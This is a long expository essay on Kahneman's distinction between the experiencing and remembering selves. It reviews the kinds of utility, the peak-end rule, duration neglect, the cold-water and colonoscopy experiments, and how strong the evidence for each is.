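# The Experiencing Self and the Remembering Self: Whose Preferences Count

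## The two selves and the kinds of utility they stand for

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished two standpoints a person can take on their own life, which he called the experiencing self and the remembering self. The experiencing self is the person as they feel from moment to moment. The remembering self is the person as they look back on a stretch of life, rate it, and use that rating to make similar choices later. Kahneman developed the distinction with several co-authors from about 1990 onwards, and it is now often cited in research on happiness, in welfare economics and in the philosophy of well-being. It matters in practice because a mostly good experience can leave a bad memory, and a mostly bad one can leave a good memory, so a person may rank two experiences in one order while living through them and in the opposite order afterwards.

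Kahneman's best-known illustration comes from *The riddle of experience vs. memory*, a TED talk (Kahneman, 2010). After one of his lectures, a man told him about listening to a recording of a symphony, some twenty minutes of glorious music that ended with a dreadful screech. The man said, with some emotion, that the screech had ruined the whole experience. Kahneman replied that the man had already had his twenty minutes, and the screech could damage only his memory of them, though the memory was all he got to keep. In *Living, and thinking about it*, Kahneman and Riis tell a general version of the story about a scratched disk and call the belief that a past experience can be ruined a "compelling cognitive illusion".

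The story is weak evidence, since it is one man's remark. It does illustrate well the difference between an experience and the memory of it, which people usually confuse, though the two are less separate than Kahneman suggests. Read (2024) points out in *Back to Kahneman* that the disappointed listener will go on reliving his disappointment and may flinch from other recordings of the same symphony, and these reactions are moments of experience too. So Kahneman seems right that the screech took nothing from the music already heard, but someone who cares only about how moments feel would still have to count its effect on later moments.

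Kahneman also explains the two selves by the questions a doctor asks. "Does it hurt now when I touch you here?" is a question for the experiencing self, and "How have you been feeling lately?" is one for the remembering self. The second is much harder than it looks because, as Kahneman and Riis observe, a person has to recall past feelings accurately and then combine feelings spread over days or weeks into a single judgement, and both steps are prone to error. They conclude that reports of current feelings have more authority than retrospective ones about how an experience felt. This leaves open which self should guide the person's next choice, and much of the later dispute is about whether the self with more authority on how an experience felt should also have more authority over that choice.

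The experiencing self is also short-lived. By a common estimate, the psychological present lasts up to three seconds. Kahneman and Riis calculate that this gives about 20,000 moments in a waking day and more than 500 million in a seventy-year life. Nearly all of them vanish without a trace. The remembering self is comparatively stable, and people can think about their lives as a whole only from its point of view. The definitions describe one person who both feels and judges, although Kahneman called the two selves "very different entities" in his talk.

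### Four utilities in one visit to the dentist

Economists and psychologists use "utility" to mean the value something has for a person, but in several different senses. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) distinguished these senses. Suppose a woman has a tooth filled. The visit takes twenty-five minutes, and once a minute she rates her discomfort from 0 (none) to 10 (unbearable).

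With each rating, she reports her moment utility, which is how good or bad her experience is at that instant. (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin call this "instant utility.") She gives a 2 to each of the first ten minutes, while she has the injection and waits for it to work. She gives a 6 to each of the ten minutes of drilling and a 1 to each of the last five, when the dentist polishes the filling. The ratings measure discomfort, so a higher number means lower utility.

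Total utility is the sum of moment utility over an episode, which here is 10 × 2 + 10 × 6 + 5 × 1, or 85 units of discomfort. With continuous ratings the sum becomes an integral. If u(t) is moment utility at time t, the total utility of an episode that lasts from 0 to T is ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt, the area under the curve. The woman never reports this total and may never think of it. An observer calculates it from her ratings by a rule that holds only under certain formal conditions. Kahneman and colleagues therefore call total utility a normative concept. It depends on a view about how moments *ought* to be combined, and that view has to be defended.

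That evening, when her husband asks how it went, she says, "Pretty bad, about a five." Remembered utility is the score a person gives an episode afterwards. Read compares it to a yardstick. The score is a judgement of quantity, and she can make it over dinner without feeling much. It is therefore different from the shudder she may feel when she remembers the drill that night, which is a new experience with its own moment utility.

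Some months later she needs another filling. She can go back to the same dentist or try a new one, and she can pay extra for sedation. Decision utility is the value an investigator infers from such choices. The dentist she books, or the amount she would pay to avoid a repeat, is evidence of how heavily the bad visit weighs in her decision. Kahneman and colleagues add a fifth notion, predicted utility, which is her belief beforehand about how the next visit will feel.

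Moment utility and total utility belong to the experiencing self, and remembered utility belongs to the remembering self. Decision utility by definition belongs to neither, but Kahneman makes the empirical claim that people decide by what they remember. He says that a patient who has had the same procedure from two surgeons will choose the surgeon who left the less bad memory, and that "the experiencing self has no voice in this choice." He extends the claim to the future, which he thinks people normally imagine as a set of memories they will have.

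The sum of 85 also depends on a decision about where the visit begins and ends. Kahneman and colleagues allow an episode to have separated parts, such as a Kenya safari and the slide shows and storytelling that follow it. Read gives the example of a party. The invitation pleases the guest, who looks forward to the evening, enjoys it, gets over the hangover and then recalls it fondly for a long while, with less and less effect. During the party the guest's mood also depends on unrelated things, such as a puppy due to arrive the next day or the pending results of a medical test. A rating taken at 10 p.m. reflects all of this at once. By the same reasoning, the woman's dread on the night before her filling, and any shudders afterwards, arguably belong in the total. Read, who had a painful colonoscopy as a doctoral student, reports that the memory still makes him double up in fear. A total that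 covers only the procedure leaves out such moments, which can recur for decades.

### From Bentham to 1997

The older idea is that utility is something felt. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher whose *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* appeared in 1789, used the word for pleasure and pain, the "sovereign masters" that in his view show people what they ought to do and determine what they will do. He did not think of pleasure as one simple sensation, and by Read's count his inventory has fourteen simple sources of pleasure and thirteen of pain, among them wealth, amity, malevolence and piety. But he held that all of them could be measured on a common scale, so that one could in principle add them up over a day or a life.

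Nineteenth-century economists kept this usage. In 1881, Francis Edgeworth imagined a perfect instrument that would continually register the intensity of a person's pleasure and trace it as a curve over time. The quantity of happiness between two dates would then be the area between the curve and the zero line. The dental sum above roughly approximates this area, using one reading a minute.

According to Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, economists then gradually gave up the felt notion of utility because nobody can observe or measure another person's pleasure. Nor did they need to, since a rational person who wants pleasant experiences will choose the things that provide them, so pleasure can be inferred from choices. Economists kept decision utility, in which saying that tea has more utility than coffee for someone means that the person picks tea, or would pay more for it. This made utility observable,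 but Kahneman and colleagues stress that if utility is whatever explains a person's choices, observing those choices cannot test the assumption that people maximise utility.

Doubts that decision utility matches experienced utility predate Kahneman's work. Mitrouchev's review *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility* (2023) credits March (1978) with first arguing that, for ordinary people, a thing's value in decision typically differs from its value in experience. The gap became the central interest of Kahneman's research programme in the 1990s, and the 1997 paper gave it a formal theory and replied to both of the economists' reasons.

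Kahneman and colleagues reply to the first objection that pleasure and pain are no more private than loudness or warmth, which psychologists have long measured. They argue that such experiences are measurable because the relation between a physical stimulus and its reported intensity has a similar shape in different people, and they say this also holds for the pleasure of sugar solutions and the pain of electric shocks. Physiological signs, including subtle facial expressions, can supplement verbal ratings. Kahneman and colleagues admit that these measures correlate only imperfectly, and propose to work with what the measures have in common. Their reply is strongest for simple bodily sensations. It is much less clear whether one scale can also cover grief, boredom and the pleasures of piety, and Read doubts that any current instrument can do it.

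They reply to the second reason with a thought experiment they credit to the economist Paul Romer. A man with profound amnesia has two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him a painful electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls back his hand, but by the next morning he has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters. They have equal decision utility for him but very different experienced utility, and an economist who watched only his choices would conclude that the shock did not matter to him.

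The example is deliberately extreme, but Kahneman and colleagues go on to observe that people can learn from personal experience to maximise only the utility they remember. If a healthy person's memory of an episode is distorted rather than missing, the choices they base on it will be distorted too. An economist then cannot treat choice as a reliable record of experience without first checking how accurate memory is.

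Kahneman returned to Bentham only in part. He adopted the classical utilitarians' idea of utility as something felt, but not their trust in people's choices. Bentham thought, for instance, that if a man would as soon have one pleasure as another, the two should count as equal, and Read identifies this faith in individual decisions as the main difference between Bentham and Kahneman. Kahneman and his co-authors also declined to endorse pleasure and pain as sovereign masters. They wrote that their analysis applies only where "a separate value judgment" has already made experienced utility a relevant standard, and that the set of such cases is "certainly not empty". Read finds this unsettling in a paper with such a title, because Bentham had no such qualms, and he tentatively concludes that the set may be very small.

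### Why the question arises

The four utilities are defined differently, but they could still agree. If the dental patient's evening verdict always rose and fell with the sum of what she felt at each moment, and she always booked according to that verdict, an adviser could use any of the four and get the same ranking of dentists. The listener with the scratched disk would report a wonderful symphony and one nasty second. There would still be two standpoints, but whose preferences count would make no practical difference.

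Now suppose a second dentist gives her the same injection and the same drilling but skips the polishing, so the visit totals 80 units instead of 85. The first visit contains every bad minute of the second plus five more, but the second ends with the drilling. If her memory depends mostly on the worst moment and the last one, and little on length, as the peak-end rule roughly holds, she may well remember the shorter visit as worse and go back to the first dentist. That choice is a mistake by total utility, because it adds five minutes of discomfort, but it is correct by remembered utility.

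The two selves can also value pleasant episodes differently. Kahneman says that if the second week of a holiday is just as good as the first, two weeks are twice as good as one for the experiencing self but barely better for the remembering self, because the second week adds no new memories. Cutting a holiday short should then matter much less to people who plan holidays for what they will remember than to people who care about their time.

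There is also reason to expect some divergence, because feeling and remembering do different jobs. In Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin's account, pain is a "stop" signal that interrupts a current harm, such as putting weight on a wounded foot, and pleasure is a "go" signal. Remembered utility governs whether to approach or avoid a situation when it recurs. Natural selection favours whatever serves fitness, and memory could serve it well enough without keeping an accurate total of pain. This makes a gap unsurprising but does not establish that one exists or how wide it is.

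What to do about a gap is a separate question. Kahneman and colleagues ask whether the amnesic's indifference between his toasters deserves respect, and suggest that he may differ less from ordinary people than is commonly assumed. His case is easier than the dental patient's in one respect, because he has no view for anyone to override, and it is hard to see what he would lose if a visitor took the left-hand toaster away. The dental patient remembers both visits, has a firm opinion about them, and would object if somebody cancelled her booking on the basis of the sum. Kahneman and Riis ask more generally what well-being is when experience and evaluation diverge, and say outright that they have no general answer. Kahneman himself later put more weight on memory than he once had.

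Mitrouchev finds the gap between decision utility and experienced utility intuitively appealing but thinks it lacks significant evidence, and he concludes that economists may have to go back to measuring welfare by people's choices. His doubt concerns the link between experience and choice. People could still misremember the sum of their moment-to-moment experiences even if most of their decisions turned out well.

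## How a remembered score is formed: the peak-end rule and duration neglect

When the dental patient tells her husband that the visit was "about a five", she has reduced twenty-five minutes of changing discomfort to a single number. In the early 1990s Kahneman and several colleagues found a simple formula that predicts such numbers fairly well. It uses only two of her ratings, the worst and the last:

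retrospective verdict ≈ (peak rating + final rating) ÷ 2

Total utility, by contrast, is the sum of all twenty-five ratings. Her worst rating was 6 and her last was 1, so the formula gives 3.5. If the dentist skips the polishing, the last rating is 6 and the formula gives 6, although the total falls from 85 to 80. Her actual answer was five, not 3.5. This does not count for much against the formula, because people use rating scales differently, and researchers test whether overall ratings of many episodes rise and fall with the peak-end average. This pattern is the peak-end rule. A related finding is duration neglect, which Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, define as "little or no independent effect of duration" on how people evaluate past episodes. The definition specifies an "independent" effect because a long episode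 may also be more intense, and people may then rate it as worse because of its intensity.

### Adding and averaging

A person could reach an overall score by adding up the moments or by averaging them. Adding seems the reasonable way to measure suffering. Fredrickson and Kahneman give the example of a patient who needs a painful injection every day. Anyone who says that nine injections are worse than seven by the pain of the eighth and ninth is measuring suffering by addition.

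Addition also satisfies temporal monotonicity, the principle that adding pain to an episode makes it worse and adding pleasure makes it better. Kahneman and colleagues derive a version of this principle from two assumptions that are hard to reject: adding neutral time to an episode leaves its total utility unchanged, and making a person feel worse at some moment cannot raise the total. If we add a neutral minute to a painful episode and then make that minute painful, the total stays the same at the first step and cannot rise at the second, so extra pain never improves an episode.

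In an average, the weights on the moments sum to one however long the episode lasts, so each new moment reduces the weight on the others. Adding a mildly unpleasant minute to a very unpleasant episode can therefore lower its discomfort score. The peak-end rule is a special case in which the peak and the final moment each get half the weight and all other moments get none.

Varey and Kahneman compared the two methods in 1992, in an experiment that Fredrickson and Kahneman summarise. The subjects felt no discomfort themselves. They read about a person who had, for example, stood in an awkward position or listened to loud drilling, and who had rated the discomfort from 0 to 10 every five minutes. The person supposedly recovered as soon as the episode ended, so there were no after-effects to consider. The episodes lasted between 15 and 35 minutes, and the discomfort followed a different course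 in each. Two of the series differ only in their last five minutes:

| Ratings | Length | Sum | Plain average | Peak-end average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-5-8 | 15 minutes | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| 2-5-8-4 | 20 minutes | 19 | 4.75 | 6 |

Subjects reliably judged the longer series less aversive, although it contains everything in the shorter one plus five more minutes of discomfort, so they cannot have been adding up the discomfort. The plain average is also lower for the longer series, so this pair cannot distinguish a plain average from a peak-end average. The support for the peak-end version comes from the whole set of episodes. In a later reanalysis, the peak and final ratings together accounted for 94% of the variance in the subjects' judgements, and duration accounted for a further 3%, which was statistically significant but very small.

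This is an unusually good fit for a psychological rule, probably in part because the task was artificial. Someone reading four numbers off a page can easily see the highest and the last, and has no feelings of their own to remember.

### Film clips in two lengths

To study people's own feelings, Fredrickson and Kahneman showed 32 Berkeley students, mostly in their twenties, short films with no plot, such as penguins diving off a glacier or a medical film of an amputation. The six pleasant and six unpleasant test clips each had a long version and a short version, which was roughly the first third of the long one. Short versions averaged about half a minute and long ones a little over a minute and a half. Each student saw half of the clips short and half long. While watching, they moved a sliding knob that lit up to seven green lights for good feelings or up to seven red lights for bad ones,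 and a computer recorded its position every second. After each clip they marked a 100-millimetre line to show how much pleasure or discomfort they had felt overall.

Tripling the length changed these scores only a little. The average pleasure score rose from 50 to 53, a difference that could easily be chance, and the average discomfort score rose from 55 to 65. The scale ended at 100, so a score of 55 could not have tripled, but it could have risen much more.

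The rise in discomfort was statistically reliable, and Fredrickson and Kahneman attribute it to what the students felt while watching, as unpleasant clips became harder to bear the longer they lasted. The average worst rating rose from 3.3 red lights in the short versions to 4.6 in the long ones, though most viewers in a separate group said the films' content had not changed. Once the researchers controlled for the peak and final ratings, the correlation between a clip's length and the students' later judgment of it almost disappeared, at .06 for pleasant clips and −.02 for unpleasant ones (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

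They warn against relying too heavily on those two figures. A longer clip offers more chances for an extreme rating, so controlling for the peak also removes some of the effect of length. They give more weight to the finding that length had a stronger effect on how bad the students felt while watching the unpleasant clips than on their later verdicts. If the students had judged the clips by adding up their discomfort, the opposite would have been true.

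The peak and the end together predicted viewers' overall ratings well, with an average correlation of .78 for pleasant clips and .69 for unpleasant ones. For the unpleasant clips, however, the peak alone predicted better, at .76, and the end added almost nothing. Discomfort tended to rise until the end of these clips, so the peak and end ratings were nearly the same. The unpleasant clips are therefore better evidence for duration neglect than for a separate effect of endings.

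Two of the pleasant clips conflicted most clearly with the idea that people add up their pleasure from moment to moment. Students who saw the long version of waves breaking on a beach gave it 45 on average, while those who saw the short version gave it 51, even though the average moment-to-moment rating stayed positive. A puppy playing with a flower also scored slightly lower in the long version, although the students enjoyed it almost to the end. Only sixteen students saw each version, so neither clip proves much by itself, but extra pleasure should not have lowered the scores if students were adding it up.

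In a second experiment, ninety-six other students ranked the clips at the end of the session. The researchers asked for help in making one videotape that would be as pleasant as possible for most people and another that would be as little unpleasant as possible. Half of the students knew about this task before they watched. For unpleasant clips, the average correlation between length and ranking was .24 among these students and .12 among those who had to rank from memory. Ranking from memory may therefore weaken the effect of length further, though the difference between the two groups was only marginally significant. Kahneman and colleagues later wrote that length did not affect these rankings at all. This slightly overstates the result, because even the students who ranked from memory placed the long unpleasant clips a little lower, and the effect was statistically significant.

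The ranking task was also a check on wording. "How much discomfort did you experience overall?" can sound like a question about the worst moment, and someone who answers it that way is not neglecting duration. But length should matter to someone trying to minimise the unpleasantness of a tape. In *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"* (2000), Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein disagreed over whether the ranking task settles the matter. Ariely and Loewenstein suspected that the students ignored length because they expected the researchers to cut the clips to whatever length they wanted. Kahneman called this a "strained reading", because the instructions described a tape made of the clips the students had just seen, and the students did not know that other versions existed. Kahneman seems right about this experiment, but in any study that relies on ratings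 alone, people may still interpret the question differently from what the researchers intended.

### Patients in pain

Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments*, studied people in much more serious discomfort than a mild film clip of a minute or two causes. They followed 154 patients who had a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible tube, and 133 who had lithotripsy, which breaks up hardened masses such as kidney stones. According to a summary by Shadmehr (2013), colonoscopies took between 4 and 67 minutes and lithotripsies between 18 and 51. Patients rated their pain once a minute, and an hour after the procedure they judged the total amount of pain they had experienced.

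Redelmeier and Kahneman found that these judgements followed the worst pain and the pain of the last three minutes. In Shadmehr's account, the peak correlated with the judgement at about .6, the end at about .4, and the two together at about .67. The pattern held for both procedures, although a colonoscopy usually hurt more at the start and lithotripsy more towards the end. Duration hardly mattered, correlating with the judgement at only .03 among the colonoscopy patients, even though their procedures varied widely in length, with a mean of 23 minutes and a standard deviation of 13.

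A correlation of .67 means that the peak and the end account for about 45% of the variance in patients' verdicts, less than half the share they explained when subjects judged series of numbers. Some of that gap is unsurprising, because one patient's 7 may be another's 5, whereas everyone who read about 2-5-8 saw the same numbers. Still, the formula leaves much of how patients remember a procedure unexplained. The evidence here is stronger that duration counts for little than that the peak and the end count for nearly everything.

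Kahneman and colleagues print the pain records of two of the colonoscopy patients. Patient A was in much more pain at the end than Patient B and, as the rule predicts, gave the worse verdict, although most people who look at the records think that B had the worse time. The physicians who performed the colonoscopies judged their patients in a similar way. Their ratings of each patient's overall discomfort agreed fairly well with the patients' own (.67). When the researchers asked them whether the patient should have had more anaesthetic, their answers had almost no relation to how long the procedure had taken (.05), though someone who wanted to reduce a patient's total pain would surely have considered its length.

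Ariely and Loewenstein object that only 17% of the patients had received no drug, and that sedatives of the kind used can distort a person's sense of time. Kahneman replies that the patients were still in pain, with an average peak of 7.7 out of 10, and that a prompt every sixty seconds makes it hard to lose track of time. He adds that the small group without anaesthesia showed no effect of duration either. The physicians' ratings are better evidence, since the physicians were wide awake and neglected duration just as much. Ariely and Loewenstein answer that a physician who knows what the drug does may allow for it when judging the patient's experience. This is possible, but it does not explain duration neglect in the film-clip studies, where nobody took a drug.

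The patients' ratings were also fairly stable. The investigators re-interviewed some of them at least a month after a colonoscopy and a year after lithotripsy. By Shadmehr's figures, the new ratings correlated with the old ones at .77 for colonoscopy and .54 for lithotripsy. The lithotripsy patients remembered their pain as 15% worse than they had an hour after the procedure. The peak and the end predicted the new ratings about as well as they had the old ones.

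### A moment that stands for the whole

To explain these results, Kahneman and colleagues propose that people construct a representative moment of an episode and judge the whole by how they feel about that moment. They call it a collage because it combines several striking moments, including the peak and the end, and need not match any particular instant. Fredrickson and Kahneman make the same point with a remark from Milan Kundera's novel *Immortality* that memory makes photographs, not films. A few photographs of a holiday do not show whether it lasted one week or three.

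On this account, when the dental patient's husband asks about her visit, she thinks of the drill, and perhaps of how she felt as she got out of the chair, and reports how bad that seems. She does not go through the visit minute by minute. A similar process may exist in simpler animals. Kahneman and colleagues cite a 1954 experiment in which the fear rats showed after repeated electric shocks depended on how strong the shocks had been, not how long they had lasted.

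The representative moment does not include duration, but people do not forget how long things take. The students who watched the films estimated that the long versions lasted about twice as long as the short ones, when they actually lasted three times as long. People also measure childbirth, hospital stays and prison sentences in units of time, so they do think duration matters. Fredrickson and Kahneman conclude that duration neglect is "an attentional phenomenon". People know the duration and would agree that it matters, but the striking moments come to mind first, and the feeling attached to them determines the overall judgment.

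If attention is the cause, drawing attention to duration should weaken the neglect, and this does seem to happen. Kahneman and colleagues report that people who choose between written descriptions of a long and a short painful episode, seen side by side, almost always pick the shorter, but that most people follow the peak-end rule when they judge a series of such descriptions one at a time. Ariely and colleagues all accept that duration counts when something makes it salient, and that for labour pain or commuting it may be the main thing a person remembers. This complicates the idea of a remembering self with a settled opinion, because the same person can rank the same remembered episodes differently when asked "How was it?" than when comparing their lengths.

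Keeping duration out of the score may even be sensible. Suppose a man who once spent two weeks in a hotel is considering three nights there. If his score already included the length of his stay, he would have to take the two weeks out before applying it to three nights. Ariely and Loewenstein think that for this reason it is normally right to store the quality of an experience separately from its length. Kahneman agrees that people store the two separately, but thinks that feelings attach only to the quality, so people often ignore length when deciding unless something draws their attention to it.

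It is less clear why the end counts. An earlier experiment by Fredrickson counts against one possible explanation, that the last moment is the freshest in memory. Her subjects talked with a new acquaintance for several hours. Some believed that the relationship would end that day, and others expected to meet the person again. Among those who thought it was over, feelings during the last conversation closely matched the verdict on the whole relationship, but this match disappeared among those who expected to continue, although the last conversation was just as recent. Fredrickson (2000), in *Extracting meaning from past affective experiences*, later suggested that peaks and endings count because they carry personal meaning. On that view, the remembering self may be responding to something that a rating of comfort from 0 to 10 does not measure. Other features of an episode also matter. Ariely,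 in *Combining Experiences Over Time*, found that people's verdicts on pain depended on its final intensity and on whether it was rising or falling in the second half, and that duration played some part when the intensity changed.

### How the rule leads to violations of temporal monotonicity

If people follow the peak-end rule, they must sometimes prefer more pain to less. A painful episode with peak P and final rating E has a discomfort score of (P + E)/2. If the episode is extended with ratings that are all above zero but no higher than P, the total pain rises and the peak stays the same. The score becomes (P + E′)/2, where E′ is the new final rating, so it falls by (E − E′)/2 if E′ is lower than E. In the series 2-5-8-4, adding the 4 lowers the score by (8 − 4)/2, or 2 points, from 8 to 6. For the dental patient, the drop is (6 − 1)/2, or 2.5 points.

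Under the formula, an added stretch of pain can improve the memory even if it contains a new worst moment, as long as the end improves by more than the peak rises. The series 2-5-8-9-2 has more total pain than 2-5-8 (26 against 15) but a lower peak-end score (5.5 against 8). The formula is only an approximation, so people may not judge such a series so leniently. For pleasant episodes the effect is reversed, and a delightful evening that continues with an hour of mild pleasure should leave a poorer memory than one that stops at its best.

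The end term causes all of this. If people scored an episode by its peak alone, they would still ignore duration, but they would never rate an episode as better because it contained more pain, since extra pain would either raise the peak or leave it unchanged. As Ariely and colleagues agree, a violation of monotonicity does not prove that people ignore duration. Someone who used the peak-end average but added half a point for the extra five minutes would score 2-5-8-4 at 6.5, still lower than 8. The film and hospital studies are therefore needed as well as examples like this one, because they measured the effect of duration directly.

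The algebra also explains why the unpleasant film clips produced no violations. All six got a worse score in their long versions, as the rule predicts for episodes that become more distressing as they go on. Prolonging pain should improve the memory of it only when the added part is milder than what came just before. If people also choose by what they remember, they should volunteer for the longer of two painful episodes when its extra minutes are milder. Kahneman and colleagues describe two tests of this idea, one in which people held their hands in cold water and one in which doctors deliberately prolonged colonoscopies by about a minute.

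## Choosing the longer pain: the cold-water and colonoscopy experiments

### Ninety seconds in cold water

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues put 32 male students at the University of California through two painful trials and asked which one they would rather repeat. In the short trial, a student held one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, which is moderately painful. In the long trial, he held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water slowly warmed to about 15 °C, which most people find less painful but still unpleasant. The long trial therefore included all the pain of the short one plus 30 seconds of milder pain.

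The researchers hid this design from the students. They said that they were studying differences between the two hands, and they warmed the water with a pump that the students could neither see nor hear. Half of the students had the short trial first and half the long one. During each trial, the student showed his discomfort on a row of lights, as in the film-clip study, this time on a scale from 0 to 14. He then spent seven minutes on a personality questionnaire. After the second trial, the experimenter told him that he would now repeat one of the first two and could choose which. (There was no third trial.)

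After 60 seconds the average reading was 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one, so the two felt about the same. The warming then lowered the reading in the long trial by 2.65 points on average. Of the 32 students, 22 (69%) chose the long trial, which none of them would have done if they had been trying to minimise their pain.

Popular accounts often give a higher figure. Shortform's *Duration Neglect*, for example, reports that 80% of participants preferred the long trial, but that figure applies only to a subgroup. Discomfort fell by at least two points for 21 of the students as the water warmed, and 17 of these (81%) chose the long trial. The other eleven felt little or no relief, and two of them reported more discomfort at the end. Six of the eleven chose the short trial and five chose the long one.

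The difference between the subgroups is evidence about why people chose as they did. Among the 21 students who felt relief, the average reading fell from 8.5 at 60 seconds to 4.4 at 90 seconds. If we take 8.5 as their peak in both trials, the peak-end formula gives a discomfort score of 8.5 for the short trial and about 6.5 for the long one, so they should prefer the long one. For students who felt no relief, the formula gives nearly equal scores, so they should have no clear preference. Both predictions held, although the eleven students without relief are too few to show that they were indifferent.

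The discomfort meter could have caused the result by making the students pay special attention to the worst and last moments. Kahneman and his co-authors therefore repeated the experiment without it on 37 new people, and 24 of them (65%) chose the long trial. On its own, this is fairly weak evidence, because a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten if people had no preference. But in the two experiments together, 46 of 69 people chose the longer pain, which would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred. It seems safe to conclude that about two-thirds of people in this situation choose the longer trial.

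### What the students remembered

After choosing, the students compared the two trials on several scales. Choosing a trial correlated .80 with remembering it as the less uncomfortable one, but only .16 with the judged length of the trials. Judged length was also almost unrelated to remembered discomfort (.08).

Kahneman and colleagues infer that the students knew which trial was longer but did not use this knowledge. One student who compared the lengths was heard to mutter, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." The researchers say that most students recalled the relative lengths correctly, but the majority was only 17 of 32. Six thought the long trial had been shorter, and nine reported no difference. For nearly half the group, failing to notice or remember the extra time could therefore be part of the explanation. The researchers suggest that some students misjudged the lengths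 because they already preferred the long trial, which is possible because they were asked about length after choosing. The correlation of .16 does suggest that knowing the lengths made little difference.

A later experiment by Schreiber and Kahneman used unpleasant noises, which make it easier to give the same person many choices. As Kahneman and colleagues describe it, one sound lasted ten seconds at 78 decibels, and another was the same ten seconds followed by four more at 66 decibels. People heard such sounds in pairs and said which they would rather hear again. They tended to choose the longer sound, and this did not change over ten decisions, five of which were between a long sound and a short one. Practice alone therefore does not seem to correct the preference, at least over a few minutes, but seeing both lengths seems to, as when people compare written descriptions.

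### Was the choice a mistake?

Kahneman and his colleagues call the students' preference for the long trial "a mistake". They found no valid reason for it, and none of the students' comments mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. They also doubt that a student who chose the long trial would have kept his hand in the water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds.

The researchers rule out several other explanations in their later account. The students were not trying to prove they could endure more pain, since all of them pulled their hands out as soon as they were allowed to. Nobody described the last 30 seconds as pleasant. Relief was stronger after the short trial than after the long one, so if the moments after an episode count towards its total utility, the short trial has a further advantage.

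The remaining explanation is that the students disliked one memory less than the other. Kahneman and his co-authors distinguish this from a willingness to suffer for the sake of a better memory. Someone could reasonably accept thirty seconds of mild pain to have a memory that bothers him less, as people accept a sore arm to get vaccinated, but the researchers saw no sign that the students were making such a trade. The students seem to have relied on their memories to judge which trial would be less unpleasant, as people do in most everyday choices.

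The towel argument is probably right that the students would have taken the towel, although nobody offered them one. A student who takes the towel is deciding about the next half-minute, while a student who picks the long trial is comparing two whole episodes from memory. If his two decisions conflict, at least one of them may be wrong, but we cannot tell which from the towel argument.

The students' false beliefs are better evidence of a mistake. On average, they said the long trial had caused less overall discomfort, been easier to cope with and been less cold at its worst. The researchers call these judgements "simply wrong", since the long trial contained all the pain of the short one and more. A student who wants less discomfort and picks the long trial because he believes it caused less has made an error by his own standard.

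The charge fits some of the answers better than others. The water in the short trial was never colder than in the long one, so anyone who said it was had misremembered, but the average difference on this question fell just short of statistical significance. The question about overall discomfort is less clear, because a student who took it to mean average discomfort was right that the long trial had less. The students also answered after they had chosen, and may have adjusted their answers to fit their choice.

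Some philosophers reject the claim that the preference must be irrational. Stephanie Beardman argues that the results can be interpreted without supposing that false memories of pain lead to irrational preferences about future pain, and *Our choice between actual and remembered pain and our flawed preferences* (2000) defends her conclusion with evidence from the science of pain. A person who knows how long each trial lasts and how it feels, and still prefers the gentler ending, has not made a factual error. The cold-water experiment cannot show how many of the students would have kept their preference with that knowledge. Nearly everyone who sees the two episodes described side by side chooses the shorter one, which suggests that few would have, though those people were only reading about pain.

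### Colonoscopies with a gentler end

A patient's memory of a colonoscopy matters more than a student's memory of a cold-water trial, because colonoscopy can detect bowel cancer early and patients who remember it as dreadful may not come back. In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman tested whether a milder ending could leave patients with better memories of the procedure and lead more of them to return. They recruited 682 outpatients in 1994 and 1995 and published the results in 2003.

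All the patients had a medical reason for the procedure. When the tip of the instrument reached the far end of the large bowel, or the doctor decided it could go no further, the staff opened a sealed envelope that assigned the patient to standard or modified care. Opening it only then kept the doctors from treating the two groups differently before that point. In standard care, the doctor took the instrument out as usual, while in modified care the doctor first let the tip rest in the rectum for up to three minutes. This is mildly uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurts less than what came just before.

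The patients rated their pain every minute, as in the 1996 study. Once the sedatives had worn off, they rated the total discomfort of the procedure on a ten-centimetre line and ranked the procedure in a list of eight unpleasant experiences, such as two days in bed with flu. Their results were as follows, with the product of average pain and duration added:

| | Standard care (345 patients) | Modified care (337 patients) |
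|---|---|---|
| Pain in the first three minutes | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Worst pain | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Duration in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Average pain × duration | 99 | 97 |
| Overall discomfort, rated afterwards | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Rank among eight experiences (8 = worst) | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

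The patients who received modified care had less pain at the end and remembered the procedure as about 10% less unpleasant. The differences in final pain, overall rating and rank were all statistically reliable. Only 3.3% of these patients gave the procedure the worst possible rating, compared with 6.7% of those who received standard care.

The effect on behaviour is much less certain. The trial's main outcome was whether patients had another colonoscopy, which the researchers tracked through billing records over a median of 5.3 years. They had recruited enough patients to have a good chance of detecting a 10% change. The difference in return rates, 53% against 48%, was not statistically significant. It represents an 18% increase in the odds of returning, but the data were compatible with anything from a 13% decrease to a 59% increase.

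After the researchers adjusted for whether patients had had a colonoscopy before, why they were having this one and whether it found anything abnormal, the odds ratio rose to 1.41 (a 41% increase in the odds of returning) and became statistically significant. The adjustment is reasonable because, by chance, fewer patients in the modified group had had a previous colonoscopy (41% against 47%) and more had normal findings (54% against 46%), and both make a return less likely. But the result is only weak evidence, because the researchers chose the three factors with a statistical procedure that selects the strongest predictors in the data, and the range of plausible increases still ran from 2% to 96%.

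Summaries often make the finding that patients returned more often after the longer colonoscopy sound firmer than it was. The published abstract of *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003) gives only the adjusted odds ratio, and Armitage (2025) writes in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak-End Rule* that return rates were "significantly higher", without mentioning the adjustment.

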